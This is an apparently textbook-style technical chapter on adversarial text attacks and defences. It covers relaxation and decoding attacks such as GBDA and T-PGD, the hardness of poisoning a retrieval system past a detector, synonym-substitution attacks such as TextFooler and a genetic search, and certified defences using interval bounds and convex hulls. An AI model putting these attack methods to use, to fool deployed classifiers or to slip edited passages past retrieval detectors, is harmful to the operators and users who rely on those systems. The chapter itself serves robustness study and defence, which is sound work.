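Relaxation keeps the search closer to the vocabulary. Instead of an arbitrary vector, the model receives a weighted mixture of token embeddings, and the attacker adjusts the weights. Each position has one free number θₖ for every token k. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

πₖ = exp(θₖ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ).

The model's input at that position is then

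e = Σₖ πₖeₖ = Eᵀπ.

This is the same multiplication that turns a one-hot vector into an embedding, except that π can have many non-zero entries. Every operation is differentiable, so the attacker can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to θₖ. After optimizing, the attacker chooses the token with the largest weight at each position.

Rounding can fail in the same way as projection. Suppose the attacker excludes "bad", since it would change the correct answer, and reaches a mixture of 0.52 "fine" and 0.48 "film" in place of "good". The mixture contributes 0.52 × 1.1 + 0.48 × (-0.4) = 0.38 to the score. The second word, "film", contributes -0.4, so the total is -0.02 and the answer flips. But rounding picks "fine", which has the largest weight, and "fine film" scores 0.7, so the answer no longer flips. If "film" had slightly more weight than "fine", rounding would give "film film",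 which flips the answer but doesn't make sense as a review.

In the toy model, a mixture is never better for the attacker than the best single token in it. The score is linear in the weights, so it is always lowest when one token has all the weight. The mixture above arises only if the attacker stops as soon as the answer flips.

In a nonlinear network, a mixture of tokens can lower the score more than any single token in it. In the toy model with the extra ReLU unit that made the gradient's ranking fail, "fine film" scores 0.7 and "film film" scores 3.7, but a mixture of five sixths "fine" and one sixth "film" in the first position scores 0.45. A perfect optimiser limited to these two words would return that mixture, although no text scores that low.

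### Making the weights sharper

Attackers can reduce the loss from rounding by pushing the weights towards a single token during the search. One method is to divide the numbers by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

πₖ = exp(θₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ/T).

At a high temperature T the weights are nearly equal, and as T approaches 0 the largest weight approaches 1. If the weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at T = 1, lowering T to 0.1 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, and the score rises from -0.02 to 0.24. At T = 0.01 the weight of "fine" is 0.9997 and the score is back at 0.7. Lowering the temperature without further optimisation is therefore just a slow form of rounding. It helps only if the attacker keeps optimising while gradually lowering T, so that the weights can shift to other tokens when a mixture stops working.

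Another method adds a penalty on the entropy of the weights,

H(π) = -Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ,

which is 0 when one token has all the weight and largest when all tokens have equal weights. For 0.52 and 0.48 it is 0.692, almost the maximum for two tokens, ln 2 = 0.693.

The entropy penalty shifts weight towards whichever token already has the most, whether or not that token fools the model. Suppose the attack's loss is the score when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so nothing pushes the score lower once the answer has flipped. If the weight on "fine" starts at 0.52, the penalty raises it to 0.533, where the score becomes positive. Unless the penalty has a very large coefficient, any further increase would raise the attack's loss by more than it reduced the penalty, so the search gets stuck there and rounding still gives "fine".

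Sampling takes a different approach. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, point to GBDA, an attack that Guo and colleagues published in 2021, as an example of relaxation. GBDA searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single mixture, using a technique known as Gumbel-softmax. For every token, the program draws a random number uₖ between 0 and 1, computes γₖ = -ln(-ln uₖ), and uses the weights

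πₖ = exp((θₖ + γₖ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((θⱼ + γⱼ)/T).

At a low temperature, almost all the weight goes to the token with the largest sum θₖ + γₖ, so each draw gives the model something close to a real text. Token k has the largest sum with probability exp(θₖ)/Σⱼ exp(θⱼ), the ordinary softmax weight. The random numbers γₖ don't depend on θ, so the gradient can still pass through the formula.

Sampling makes it harder for the optimiser to exploit mixtures that correspond to no text. With the extra ReLU unit, the mixture of five sixths "fine" and one sixth "film" scores 0.45. Low-temperature draws with the same probabilities are almost always close to one of the two real texts, and their average score is about 5/6 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 3.7 = 1.2. An attacker who minimises this average has no reason to prefer the mixture to "fine", which scores 0.7. Once the distribution is good enough, the attacker can draw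 several real texts from it and test each one.

### Why the gradient vanishes near a single token

Sharper weights make rounding safer but make the search harder. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss for θₖ is

∂L/∂θₖ = (1/T) πₖ(eₖ - e)·g,

where e is the current mixture and g is the gradient of the loss for that mixture. Suppose that one token a has almost all the weight. For every other token πₖ is close to 0, and for a itself the difference eₐ - e is close to 0. All the entries are then close to 0, however harmful another token would be.

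For a mixture of "fine" and "film" in the toy model at T = 1, the gradient of the score with respect to the θ of "film" is -1.5 times the product of the two weights. With weights of 0.52 and 0.48, the gradient is -0.374. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, it is -0.0015, about 250 times smaller in magnitude. Lowering the temperature increases the factor 1/T, but the smaller weight shrinks exponentially, which more than offsets the increase.

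The softmax causes this problem, not the model. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, which attackers use to rank token swaps, has no factor πₖ and stays informative at a real text. Swap ranking evaluates the gradient at real tokens and then jumps a long way, whereas relaxation takes short steps but must start away from real tokens to get a useful gradient. The search barely moves if the weights start too close to the original text, but if they start nearly equal, the early gradients measure how the model responds to a blend of the whole vocabulary.

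### Relaxation as a measure of vulnerability

A relaxed search can also serve to measure how sensitive a model is, without producing a text. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider an attacker who paraphrases a sentence so that a reference model's vector for it barely changes, while the target model's vector changes a lot. They describe small, gradual rewordings by a vector u. To a second-order approximation, the squared distance that the target's vector moves is uᵀAu, and the squared distance that the reference vector moves is uᵀBu. The matrices A and B come from the two models' derivatives. If the reference vector may move by at most η, the target's vector can move by at most

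η√λ*, where λ* is the maximum of uᵀAu / uᵀBu over all u other than 0.

For example, with λ* = 9 and η = 0.1, the target's vector can move by up to 0.3. If some rewording changes the target's vector but not the reference vector, the ratio of the two changes has no upper limit, so the theory applies only if no such direction exists or the user removes it.

The direction of the movement also affects whether the answer flips. For a linear classifier on top of the target's vector, the paper divides the distance to the decision boundary by the largest movement towards it per unit of η. If the result is less than η, the approximation predicts that the answer can flip.

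The prediction concerns continuous changes, and there may be no real paraphrase in the worst direction. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari keep the space of texts discrete and use the continuous relaxation only as a local approximation. One successful paraphrase proves that the model is vulnerable, but failing to find one in a list of paraphrases doesn't prove that it is robust. The paper connects the discrete and continuous settings with a condition on how densely the tested paraphrases must cover the neighbourhood.

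### Letting a language model choose the tokens

In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (2023), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues replace projection with a decoder trained to produce text. Their attack, T-PGD, uses BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words. BERT's last component, the masked-language-model head, turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier research had found that this head can reconstruct a sentence quite accurately even from the vectors in BERT's middle layers.

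The attacker fine-tunes a local copy of BERT on the task and uses its gradients. The model under attack, the victim, only has to return its answers. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Mask one random word and add a small random perturbation to the embeddings.
2. Run the perturbed embeddings through the first layers of the local BERT, 7 to 11 depending on the dataset, and decode the resulting vectors into a text.
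3. Send the text to the victim if it is new and more similar to the original than any earlier candidate. Stop if the victim answers incorrectly, the similarity is above a threshold, and no word has become its antonym.
4. Otherwise, take a gradient step on the perturbation, shorten it if it has left the perturbation ball, and decode again.

Step 4 continues from the perturbed embeddings rather than the embeddings of the decoded text, so small steps can add up until the decoder switches to another token. But when projection is repeated during optimisation, each projection discards the progress made since the last one.

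The decoder also has more to work with than a nearest-token rule does. The vectors it receives contain information about the neighbouring words, so it can choose a token that fits the sentence. To keep the text close to the original, Yuan and colleagues add a second loss term that penalises perturbations from which the decoder can't reconstruct the input.

Decoding is still a form of rounding, and a decoded text may not have the same effect as the vector it came from. But T-PGD produces many texts along the way and tests the promising ones on the victim model, so a failed decoding wastes only one attempt.

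The table shows results against RoBERTa, although the gradients came from BERT. BERT-Attack was the most successful of the word-replacement attacks compared, and it requires access to RoBERTa's confidence scores. A separate sentence encoder scores similarity, with 1 for identical meaning. SST-2 involves classifying short film reviews, and MNLI involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each test used 1,000 texts that RoBERTa had classified correctly.

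| Task | BERT-Attack: success | Similarity | GBDA: success | Similarity | T-PGD: success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.5% | 0.88 | 58.1% | 0.64 | 94.8% | 0.89 |
| MNLI | 91.3% | 0.89 | 59.3% | 0.67 | 94.6% | 0.91 |
| AG's News | 82.6% | 0.85 | 69.0% | 0.69 | 99.3% | 0.87 |

T-PGD did clearly better than GBDA, the attack based on relaxation. Against another model, XLNet, GBDA changed 45% of the words in the SST-2 reviews and T-PGD only 15%. GBDA's reviews scored as more natural under the language model GPT-2, but they were further from the originals in meaning. T-PGD's developers made this comparison, and they ran GBDA without access to the victim's gradients, so it doesn't show what relaxation can achieve in a white-box attack.

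Automatic similarity scores can miss a change in the correct label, so Yuan and colleagues also asked three people to label 100 unaltered SST-2 reviews, 100 altered by T-PGD and 100 altered by BERT-Attack. The judges agreed with the original label on 92% of the unaltered reviews, 68% of T-PGD's and 48% of BERT-Attack's. If the judges were as accurate on the altered reviews as on the unaltered ones, the correct label had changed in about 29% of T-PGD's reviews and 52% of BERT-Attack's. These shares would be lower if some reviews had become so unclear that the judges had to guess. T-PGD preserved meaning better than BERT-Attack, but it still changed the correct label in a substantial share of its reported successes, so those aren't adversarial examples.

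In further tests on SST-2, replacing the gradient steps with random perturbations lowered the success rate from 94–97% to 47–57%, depending on the victim model. The gradient therefore contributes a great deal, but masking a word and decoding a randomly perturbed text still fooled the model about half the time. Removing the reconstruction term raised the success rate to 99–100%, but similarity fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8 and the texts contained roughly twice as many new grammatical errors.

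The attack needs more queries than some of its competitors. Against XLNet it used 211 per review, compared with 67 for BERT-Attack. A version with fewer steps used 90 and succeeded on 89% of the reviews. The attacker doesn't need the target model's training data. When the local model was trained on Amazon reviews instead of SST-2, the success rate against BERT fell from 97.0% to 96.4%.

### How hard the exact problem is

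All these methods are heuristics, so they can miss a successful text even when one exists. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) argues that no efficient method can always find one, and that the difficulty comes from having to use whole tokens. The argument concerns a search system that compares the vectors of stored passages with that of a query. The attacker edits a passage so that its vector is similar enough to the query's for the system to return it, but not so similar that a detector flags it. The problem is to decide whether any passage within r token edits has a cosine similarity to the query between these two thresholds.

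Gowda states that this problem is NP-hard for piecewise-linear encoders, such as networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. The proof starts from the closest vector problem, which is NP-hard. Given vectors b₁, …, bₙ and a target t, the task is to find whole numbers z₁, …, zₙ that bring the sum Σᵢ zᵢbᵢ as close as possible to t. The construction uses a vocabulary of n tokens, where token i has embedding bᵢ. Its encoder adds up the embeddings of the tokens that occur in the passage, regardless of order, and applies a ReLU to each coordinate. As long as no coordinate of the sum is negative, the ReLU changes nothing, and choosing a passage means choosing 0 or 1 for each token.

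The task would be much easier if tokens could have fractional weights. Suppose three tokens contribute 3, 5 and 9 to a total that has to be 11. With fractional weights, there are many solutions, such as 9 + 0.4 × 5. With whole tokens, each used at most once, there is no solution, because the possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17. With 50 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

Gowda claims a polynomial-time solution to the continuous version of the problem, in which the attacker can move the embedding freely. This holds only within a region where the same ReLUs stay active. A large network can have exponentially many such regions, so the result doesn't make the continuous problem easy for the whole network.

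The proof for whole tokens is short and leaves gaps. The closest vector problem allows any whole numbers, but the construction allows only 0 and 1. The problem also requires a small distance, whereas cosine similarity measures an angle and ignores length. The conclusion is still plausible because Lei and colleagues derived their hardness result from the subset-sum problem, which also allows only 0 or 1 for each number.

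Even if the proof were complete, NP-hardness would describe only the worst case over all encoders of this type, including ones with embeddings chosen to make the search difficult. The search could still be easy for a trained model, and an attacker may not need the best solution. In Gowda's experiments, a greedy search that replaced about four or five words per passage with synonyms got 80% to 100% of the passages past the detector, and the search system returned them as often as before.

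## Using distance between word vectors to limit word substitutions

An attacker who replaces whole words needs a rule for which replacements are allowed, because some replacements, such as "bad" for "good", change the correct answer. Writing such a rule by hand for tens of thousands of words would take too long, so most attacks allow a replacement if its word vector is close enough to that of the original word. The attacker uses these vectors only to measure distance, so they can come from a different embedding matrix than the model's own.

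Every replacement is a real word, so the result is always text. But a short distance between two word vectors doesn't guarantee that the substitution will seem small to a reader.

### From distances to a substitution set

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖₂‖v‖₂).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths have no effect. The table compares the other words in the toy vocabulary with "good".

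| Word | Cosine similarity to "good" | L2 distance from "good" | Score after replacing "good" in "good film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.99 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| fine | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| bad | 0.73 | 0.80 | -0.3 |
| film | -0.79 | 2.02 | -0.8 |

A substitution set is the list of words allowed to replace a given word. With a minimum cosine of 0.9, the set for "good" contains "great" and "fine", and lowering the minimum to 0.7 adds "bad". An attacker can instead take a fixed number of nearest neighbours. For "good", the two nearest preserve its meaning, but the third is "bad". This method supplies replacements even for a word without synonyms, so attackers often combine it with a threshold.

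Cosine similarity ranks "great" as the closest word and L2 distance ranks "fine" first. This disagreement disappears if every vector has length 1, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, because then

‖u - v‖₂² = 2 - 2cos(u, v).

For such vectors, a minimum cosine of 0.9 is the same rule as a maximum distance of 0.447.

Word Mover's Distance extends the idea to whole texts. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its words, and the distance is the least work needed to turn one set of weights into the other:

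WMD = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ‖eᵢ - eⱼ‖₂,

where Tᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the weight moved from word i of the first text to word j of the second. All the weight must leave the first text's words and fill the second's. From "good film" to "fine film", half the weight moves 0.45, so the distance is 0.22. To "bad film" it is 0.40, and to "film good" it is 0, since word order doesn't count.

The distance shrinks as texts get longer. In a 200-word review, replacing one "good" with "bad" changes the distance by at most 0.8/200 = 0.004, even if that word determines whether the review is positive or negative. A limit on each replaced word avoids this problem.

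### Opposites are neighbours

All of these measures depend on what the vectors encode. When vectors are learned from context, words with opposite meanings often end up close together, as Miyato and colleagues found with "good" and "bad".

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) gives more examples from GloVe. The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west". An attacker who allowed the five nearest neighbours as substitutes could change "an expensive restaurant" to "an inexpensive restaurant". A stricter threshold wouldn't reliably help, because "cheaper" is closer to "expensive" than "costly" is.

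### Counter-fitting

Mrkšić and colleagues use lists of synonyms and antonyms to correct the vectors after training. Their method, counter-fitting, measures distance as d(u, w) = 1 - cos(u, w) and minimises the sum of three penalties. A prime marks the corrected vectors.

- Antonyms should be far apart. Each antonym pair adds max(0, 1 - d(u′, w′)), which reaches 0 when the two vectors are at right angles.
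- Synonyms should be close together. Each synonym pair adds d(u′, w′).
- Old neighbours should stay neighbours. Each pair that started within 0.2 of each other adds max(0, d(u′, w′) - d(u, w)), which penalises only moves apart.

In the toy vocabulary, "good" and "bad" are 0.27 apart, so they add 0.73 to the first penalty. "Fine" and "bad" are even closer, at 0.09. If the lists have "good" and "bad" as antonyms and "good" and "fine" as synonyms, but leave out "fine" and "bad", the third penalty keeps "fine" near "bad" while the second pulls it towards "good". The result is a compromise, and how well it separates the opposites depends partly on how complete the lists are.

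The lists came from WordNet and PPDB, a database of paraphrases. They held 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the correction took less than two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the vectors on SimLex-999, word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning. For GloVe, the rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58. For Paragram vectors, which are trained on paraphrases, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74. Individual annotators reach 0.78 on average. Antonyms helped GloVe more than synonyms did. The WordNet antonyms alone raised its correlation to 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the PPDB synonyms alone.

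After counter-fitting, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive", but "afford" now was. The neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC", which are related but not synonyms. Among the Paragram vectors' worst errors, counter-fitting corrected the pair "sunset" and "sunrise" but not "bride" and "groom" or "breakfast" and "dinner". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, a 2017 paper on a successor method, criticises counter-fitting for moving each pair without regard to its relation to other words.

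### A genetic attack with eight neighbours per word

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used counter-fitted GloVe vectors to attack models whose confidence scores they could see but whose parameters they couldn't. A single change works as follows:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
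2. Take its eight nearest neighbours and discard any beyond a distance limit.
3. Keep the four that a language model rates as fitting best into the surrounding text.
4. Choose the one that most increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

A genetic algorithm combines such changes. It starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one change, and the most successful copies are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Each new copy takes each word at random from one of two parents and then gets another change. The search stops after 20 generations or when a copy fools the model.

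The attack fooled an LSTM on 97% of IMDB reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying single changes greedily, without the genetic algorithm, succeeded on 52%. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the genetic attack succeeded on 70% of examples. The SNLI sentences it could change have only nine words on average, so it had fewer places to make a swap.

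The distance limit is 0.5, but sources differ on whether it applies to the distance or its square. Alzantot and colleagues describe it as a Euclidean (L2) distance, which would correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.875 for vectors of length 1. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of text attacks, applies the limit to the squared distance, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75. Morris and colleagues also give 0.75.

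The search also measures distance from the current word, not the original one. With an L2 limit of 0.5 in the toy vocabulary, "good" can't become "bad" directly, because they are 0.80 apart. But it can become "fine" and then "bad", because each of those steps is 0.45. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, note that the original attack can replace the same word several times and so drift away from its meaning. They also linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its permitted neighbours. One connected group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so giving all linked words one shared code would make these opposites indistinguishable to the model.

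### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaced the genetic algorithm with a faster greedy search, called TextFooler. Like other attacks without gradients, it ranks the words by deleting each in turn, and it leaves out stop words such as "the". Then it takes the words in that order and collects up to 50 neighbours of each in a counter-fitted space, with a minimum cosine of 0.7. (Morris and colleagues give the minimum as 0.5.)

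Each candidate must have the same part of speech as the original word. The altered text must also be similar enough to the original, as measured with a sentence encoder, which turns a whole sentence into one vector. If any remaining candidates change the model's answer, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it picks the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

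The table gives the results against BERT.

| Task | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

TextFooler's success depended heavily on its ranking of words. When it changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes fell only to 68.3%. The check on sentence similarity had less effect on success, since accuracy fell to 6.2% without it and 11.5% with it, but it did filter out some poor replacements. In a review that called animated faces "very expressive", the attack replaced "expressive" with "diction" without the check and with "affective" when the check was used.

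Some bad substitutions passed both filters. In one sentence, "shows" became "testify", a synonym for a different sense of the word. In another, "biking" became "motorcycle". Whether a substitution is acceptable also depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" barely affects the sentiment of a review, but "a girl is running" no longer follows from a sentence about a kid.

### How the limit determines the success rate

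Ebrahimi and colleagues had already tried gradient-guided swaps on whole words, with stricter rules. The replacement's vector needed a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original word's vector. The two words also had to be the same part of speech and could not be forms of the same word, and stop words could not be replaced. Against a convolutional network trained on short film reviews, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly.

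Some of the 41 are surprising. In a negative review, the sentence "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable" got a positive label when "terrific" replaced "good". "Terrific" is more positive than "good", but it still describes only the title.

TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network of the same design from 78.0% to 2.8% on similar reviews. Access to the model can't explain the difference, because TextFooler used no gradients and so had less access. But it had many more permitted replacements and changed 14.3% of the words, about three in a typical 20-word review.

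Morris and colleagues tested whether the looser limits preserve meaning. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, showed the original and altered texts side by side, and asked ten crowd workers per pair to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They set 4 as the minimum for an acceptable example. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

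The developers' tests had been more favourable. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge the sentiment of altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. For TextFooler, judges gave the original and altered texts the same label for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI examples. They rated the similarity of the two versions at an average of 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI, where 1 meant similar and 0 dissimilar.

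Part of this gap comes from asking people different questions. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. A change in meaning also often leaves the correct label unchanged. One altered review in their paper calls a film "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" where the original called it "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". Those substitutions change both the meaning and the label, but replacing only "ride" with "motorbike" would make the sentence absurd without making the review negative. A text can therefore change the original's meaning and still be an adversarial example, although an attacker who must avoid suspicion has to do more than preserve the label.

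To choose better thresholds, Morris and colleagues asked workers to rate pairs of single words and then whole passages. They chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between word vectors and 0.98 between sentence vectors, and they rejected any text with new grammatical errors. The table compares TextFooler with this stricter version. The last column removes the minimum for word vectors but keeps the other two rules.

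| Dataset | Meaning preserved, TextFooler | Meaning preserved, strict | Success, TextFooler | Success, strict | Success, strict without the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

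The word limit made by far the largest difference. Removing the sentence-vector check instead raised the attack success rate to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and removing the grammar check raised it by at most two percentage points. The strict version's texts were also harder to recognise: workers judging whether a review was real or computer-altered were right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler and 50% for guessing.

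Differences in limits can also make one search method look better than another. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the genetic attack, but with equal limits the genetic search did slightly better. It succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search, under TextFooler's limits, and 12.0% compared with 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed over 40 times as many model queries in both cases.

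Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But a careful attacker could probably succeed more often than the low success rates suggest. The 0.9 threshold is based on average ratings, so it also excludes some good synonyms, and it doesn't limit an attacker who rewrites whole phrases.

Attacks still use word vectors to limit substitutions. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (June 2026) presents a genetic attack guided by GloVe and reports that it reduces accuracy more than other leading techniques. Because the limits matter so much, such a comparison shows which search method is better only if every attack chooses from the same sets of substitutes.

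### Checking all permitted texts at once

A substitution set also allows a stronger test than an attack: a certificate, which is a proof that no combination of permitted replacements changes the model's answer. Testing every combination is usually impractical. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, for example, the median IMDB review has 10³¹ permitted versions.

Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates a lowest and highest possible value for every number in the network. At the input, the bounds for coordinate j of a word come from its substitution set S:

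lⱼ = min over w in S of e(w)ⱼ, and uⱼ = max over w in S of e(w)ⱼ.

These intervals form a box that contains the embedding of every permitted word. The calculation then passes the bounds through the network. The lowest value of a weighted sum uses each input's lower bound where its weight is positive and its upper bound where its weight is negative. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the input's bounds gives the output's bounds. The smallest and largest possible products of two uncertain numbers are among the four products of their bounds.

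In the toy review, suppose that "good" may become "fine" or "great" and that "film" must stay. The first word's vector then has a first coordinate between 0.8 and 1.4 and a second between 0.1 and 0.9. Adding the vector for "film" changes these intervals to -0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 1.1. The score is the first coordinate plus three times the second, so it is at least -0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.7. This is above 0, so no permitted swap changes the answer. The bound is exact here because "fine" has the lowest value of both coordinates.

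If a looser threshold lets "bad" into the set, the lower bound falls to -0.5 and the certificate fails. "Bad film" itself scores -0.3. The bound is 0.2 lower because the box also includes the corner (0.8, -0.3), which combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "bad" and isn't the vector of any word. A certificate can therefore fail because the substitution set contains a wrong word or because the box contains points that aren't words.

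### Training for a certificate

Bounds calculated for an ordinary network are almost always too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to minimise

(1 - κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss,

where κ rises during training and the boxes grow from single points to full size. They keep the GloVe vectors fixed but add a trainable layer that transforms each one before the program calculates its box. Training can then rearrange the words so that the boxes fit them more closely. Without this arrangement, they could certify at most 52.2% of the development examples.

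The table shows the results for a convolutional network on IMDB. The substitution sets follow those of Alzantot and colleagues, but are always based on the original word, so the attacker can't move further and further from it through repeated substitutions.

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random permitted replacements added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
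| Minimising the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Each network's accuracy against every permitted combination of substitutions must lie between the two figures in its row. For the last network, the two figures are less than one percentage point apart. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. An LSTM reached a certified accuracy of 63.0%, and the best model on SNLI reached 72.7%.

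Getting the certificate lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. The certificate also covers only the listed replacements, so a synonym missing from the list, an added word or a change in word order could still flip the answer.

### Limiting the number of swaps

A separate box for each word allows the attacker to replace every word at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allow at most δ replacements and use a smaller region. Let x be the embeddings of the original text, joined into one vector, and let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of all texts with a single permitted swap. The region consists of all weighted averages of x and the points

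x + δ(pₘ - x), for m = 1, …, M.

Suppose δ = 2 and a text has swaps m and n at different positions. Its vector is x + (pₘ - x) + (pₙ - x), which is inside the region because it is halfway between the corners x + 2(pₘ - x) and x + 2(pₙ - x). The program runs each of the M + 1 corners through the first layer, takes the lowest and highest results, and uses ordinary intervals for the later layers.

Huang and colleagues trained character-level models on short film reviews and allowed at most three typos in each, so that they could test every permitted combination. Each typo replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. An attack can miss many of the combinations that fool a model. A model trained on adversarial examples classified 74.9% of the reviews correctly under a gradient-based attack, but only 25.8% when tested on every combination, up to 1.4 million per review. A model trained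 with bounds scored 73.1% on both tests. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% after ordinary training.

With synonym swaps, the three training methods were much closer in accuracy. When tested against every combination of up to three swaps, accuracy was 69.8% after ordinary training, 74.6% after adversarial training and 76.5% after training with bounds. No review had more than 5,136 permitted versions, so there were fewer versions the attack could miss.

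Counter-fitting also helps here because it places synonyms closer together, which shrinks the region and tightens the bounds. When Huang and colleagues replaced GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, the share of examples they could certify rose by up to 33.2%, though ordinary accuracy fell slightly.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) states that interval methods do not apply to character-level and subword models. The experiments with typos contradict this for character-level models. Subword models do pose a difficulty, because a replacement may have more or fewer tokens than the original word, which misaligns the bounds for later positions.

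### Why the boxes grow loose in deep networks

Interval calculations treat every number as if it could vary independently of the others. Suppose a and b each lie between -1 and 1, and a layer computes a + b and a - b. Both results lie between -2 and 2. If the next layer again computes the sum and the difference, it gets 2a and 2b, which also lie between -2 and 2. But the interval calculation doesn't record that a + b and a - b come from the same two numbers, so it returns -4 to 4, which is twice as wide as it should be. Each further pair of such layers doubles that factor, so after 12 layers the interval is 64 times too wide.

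Real layers differ from this example, but the same loss of information occurs whenever several units depend on the same inputs. Jia and colleagues suggest this loss as a reason for the LSTM's lower certified accuracy, since an LSTM carries its memory through a long chain of calculations. Huang and colleagues tested only networks with few layers and expected looser bounds in deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, a 2022 paper, reports that the method gave no usable result on BERT, which has 12 layers.

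### Convex hulls

Part of the looseness arises at the input, where the box contains more than it has to. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replace it with the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the permitted words' embeddings:

{Σₖ wₖeₖ : wₖ ≥ 0, Σₖ wₖ = 1}, with k running over the substitution set.

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the words. For "good", "fine" and "great", it is a triangle with an area of 0.04. The box has an area of 0.48, and a perturbation ball around "good" that reaches both replacements has an area of about 1.0. The differences can be far greater with hundreds of dimensions instead of two.

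Dong and colleagues use the hull for adversarial training. For each word, the program searches for the weights on the permitted words that increase the model's loss most. It uses the same softmax formula as attacks by relaxation, and adds an entropy penalty to favour a single real word. Training then adjusts the model and the embeddings of all the permitted words together. The table shows accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack and under PWWS, another attack that replaces words with synonyms.

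| Region used in training | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 ball | 20.1% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Box, minimising the bound | 64.7% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Convex hull | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

The ball, which ignores where a word's synonyms lie, gave the least protection. The entropy penalty helped mainly against PWWS, where leaving it out reduced one model's accuracy from 75.7% to 61.6%. The trained embeddings were also useful on their own. An LSTM initialized with them and then trained normally reached 73.4% accuracy under attack.

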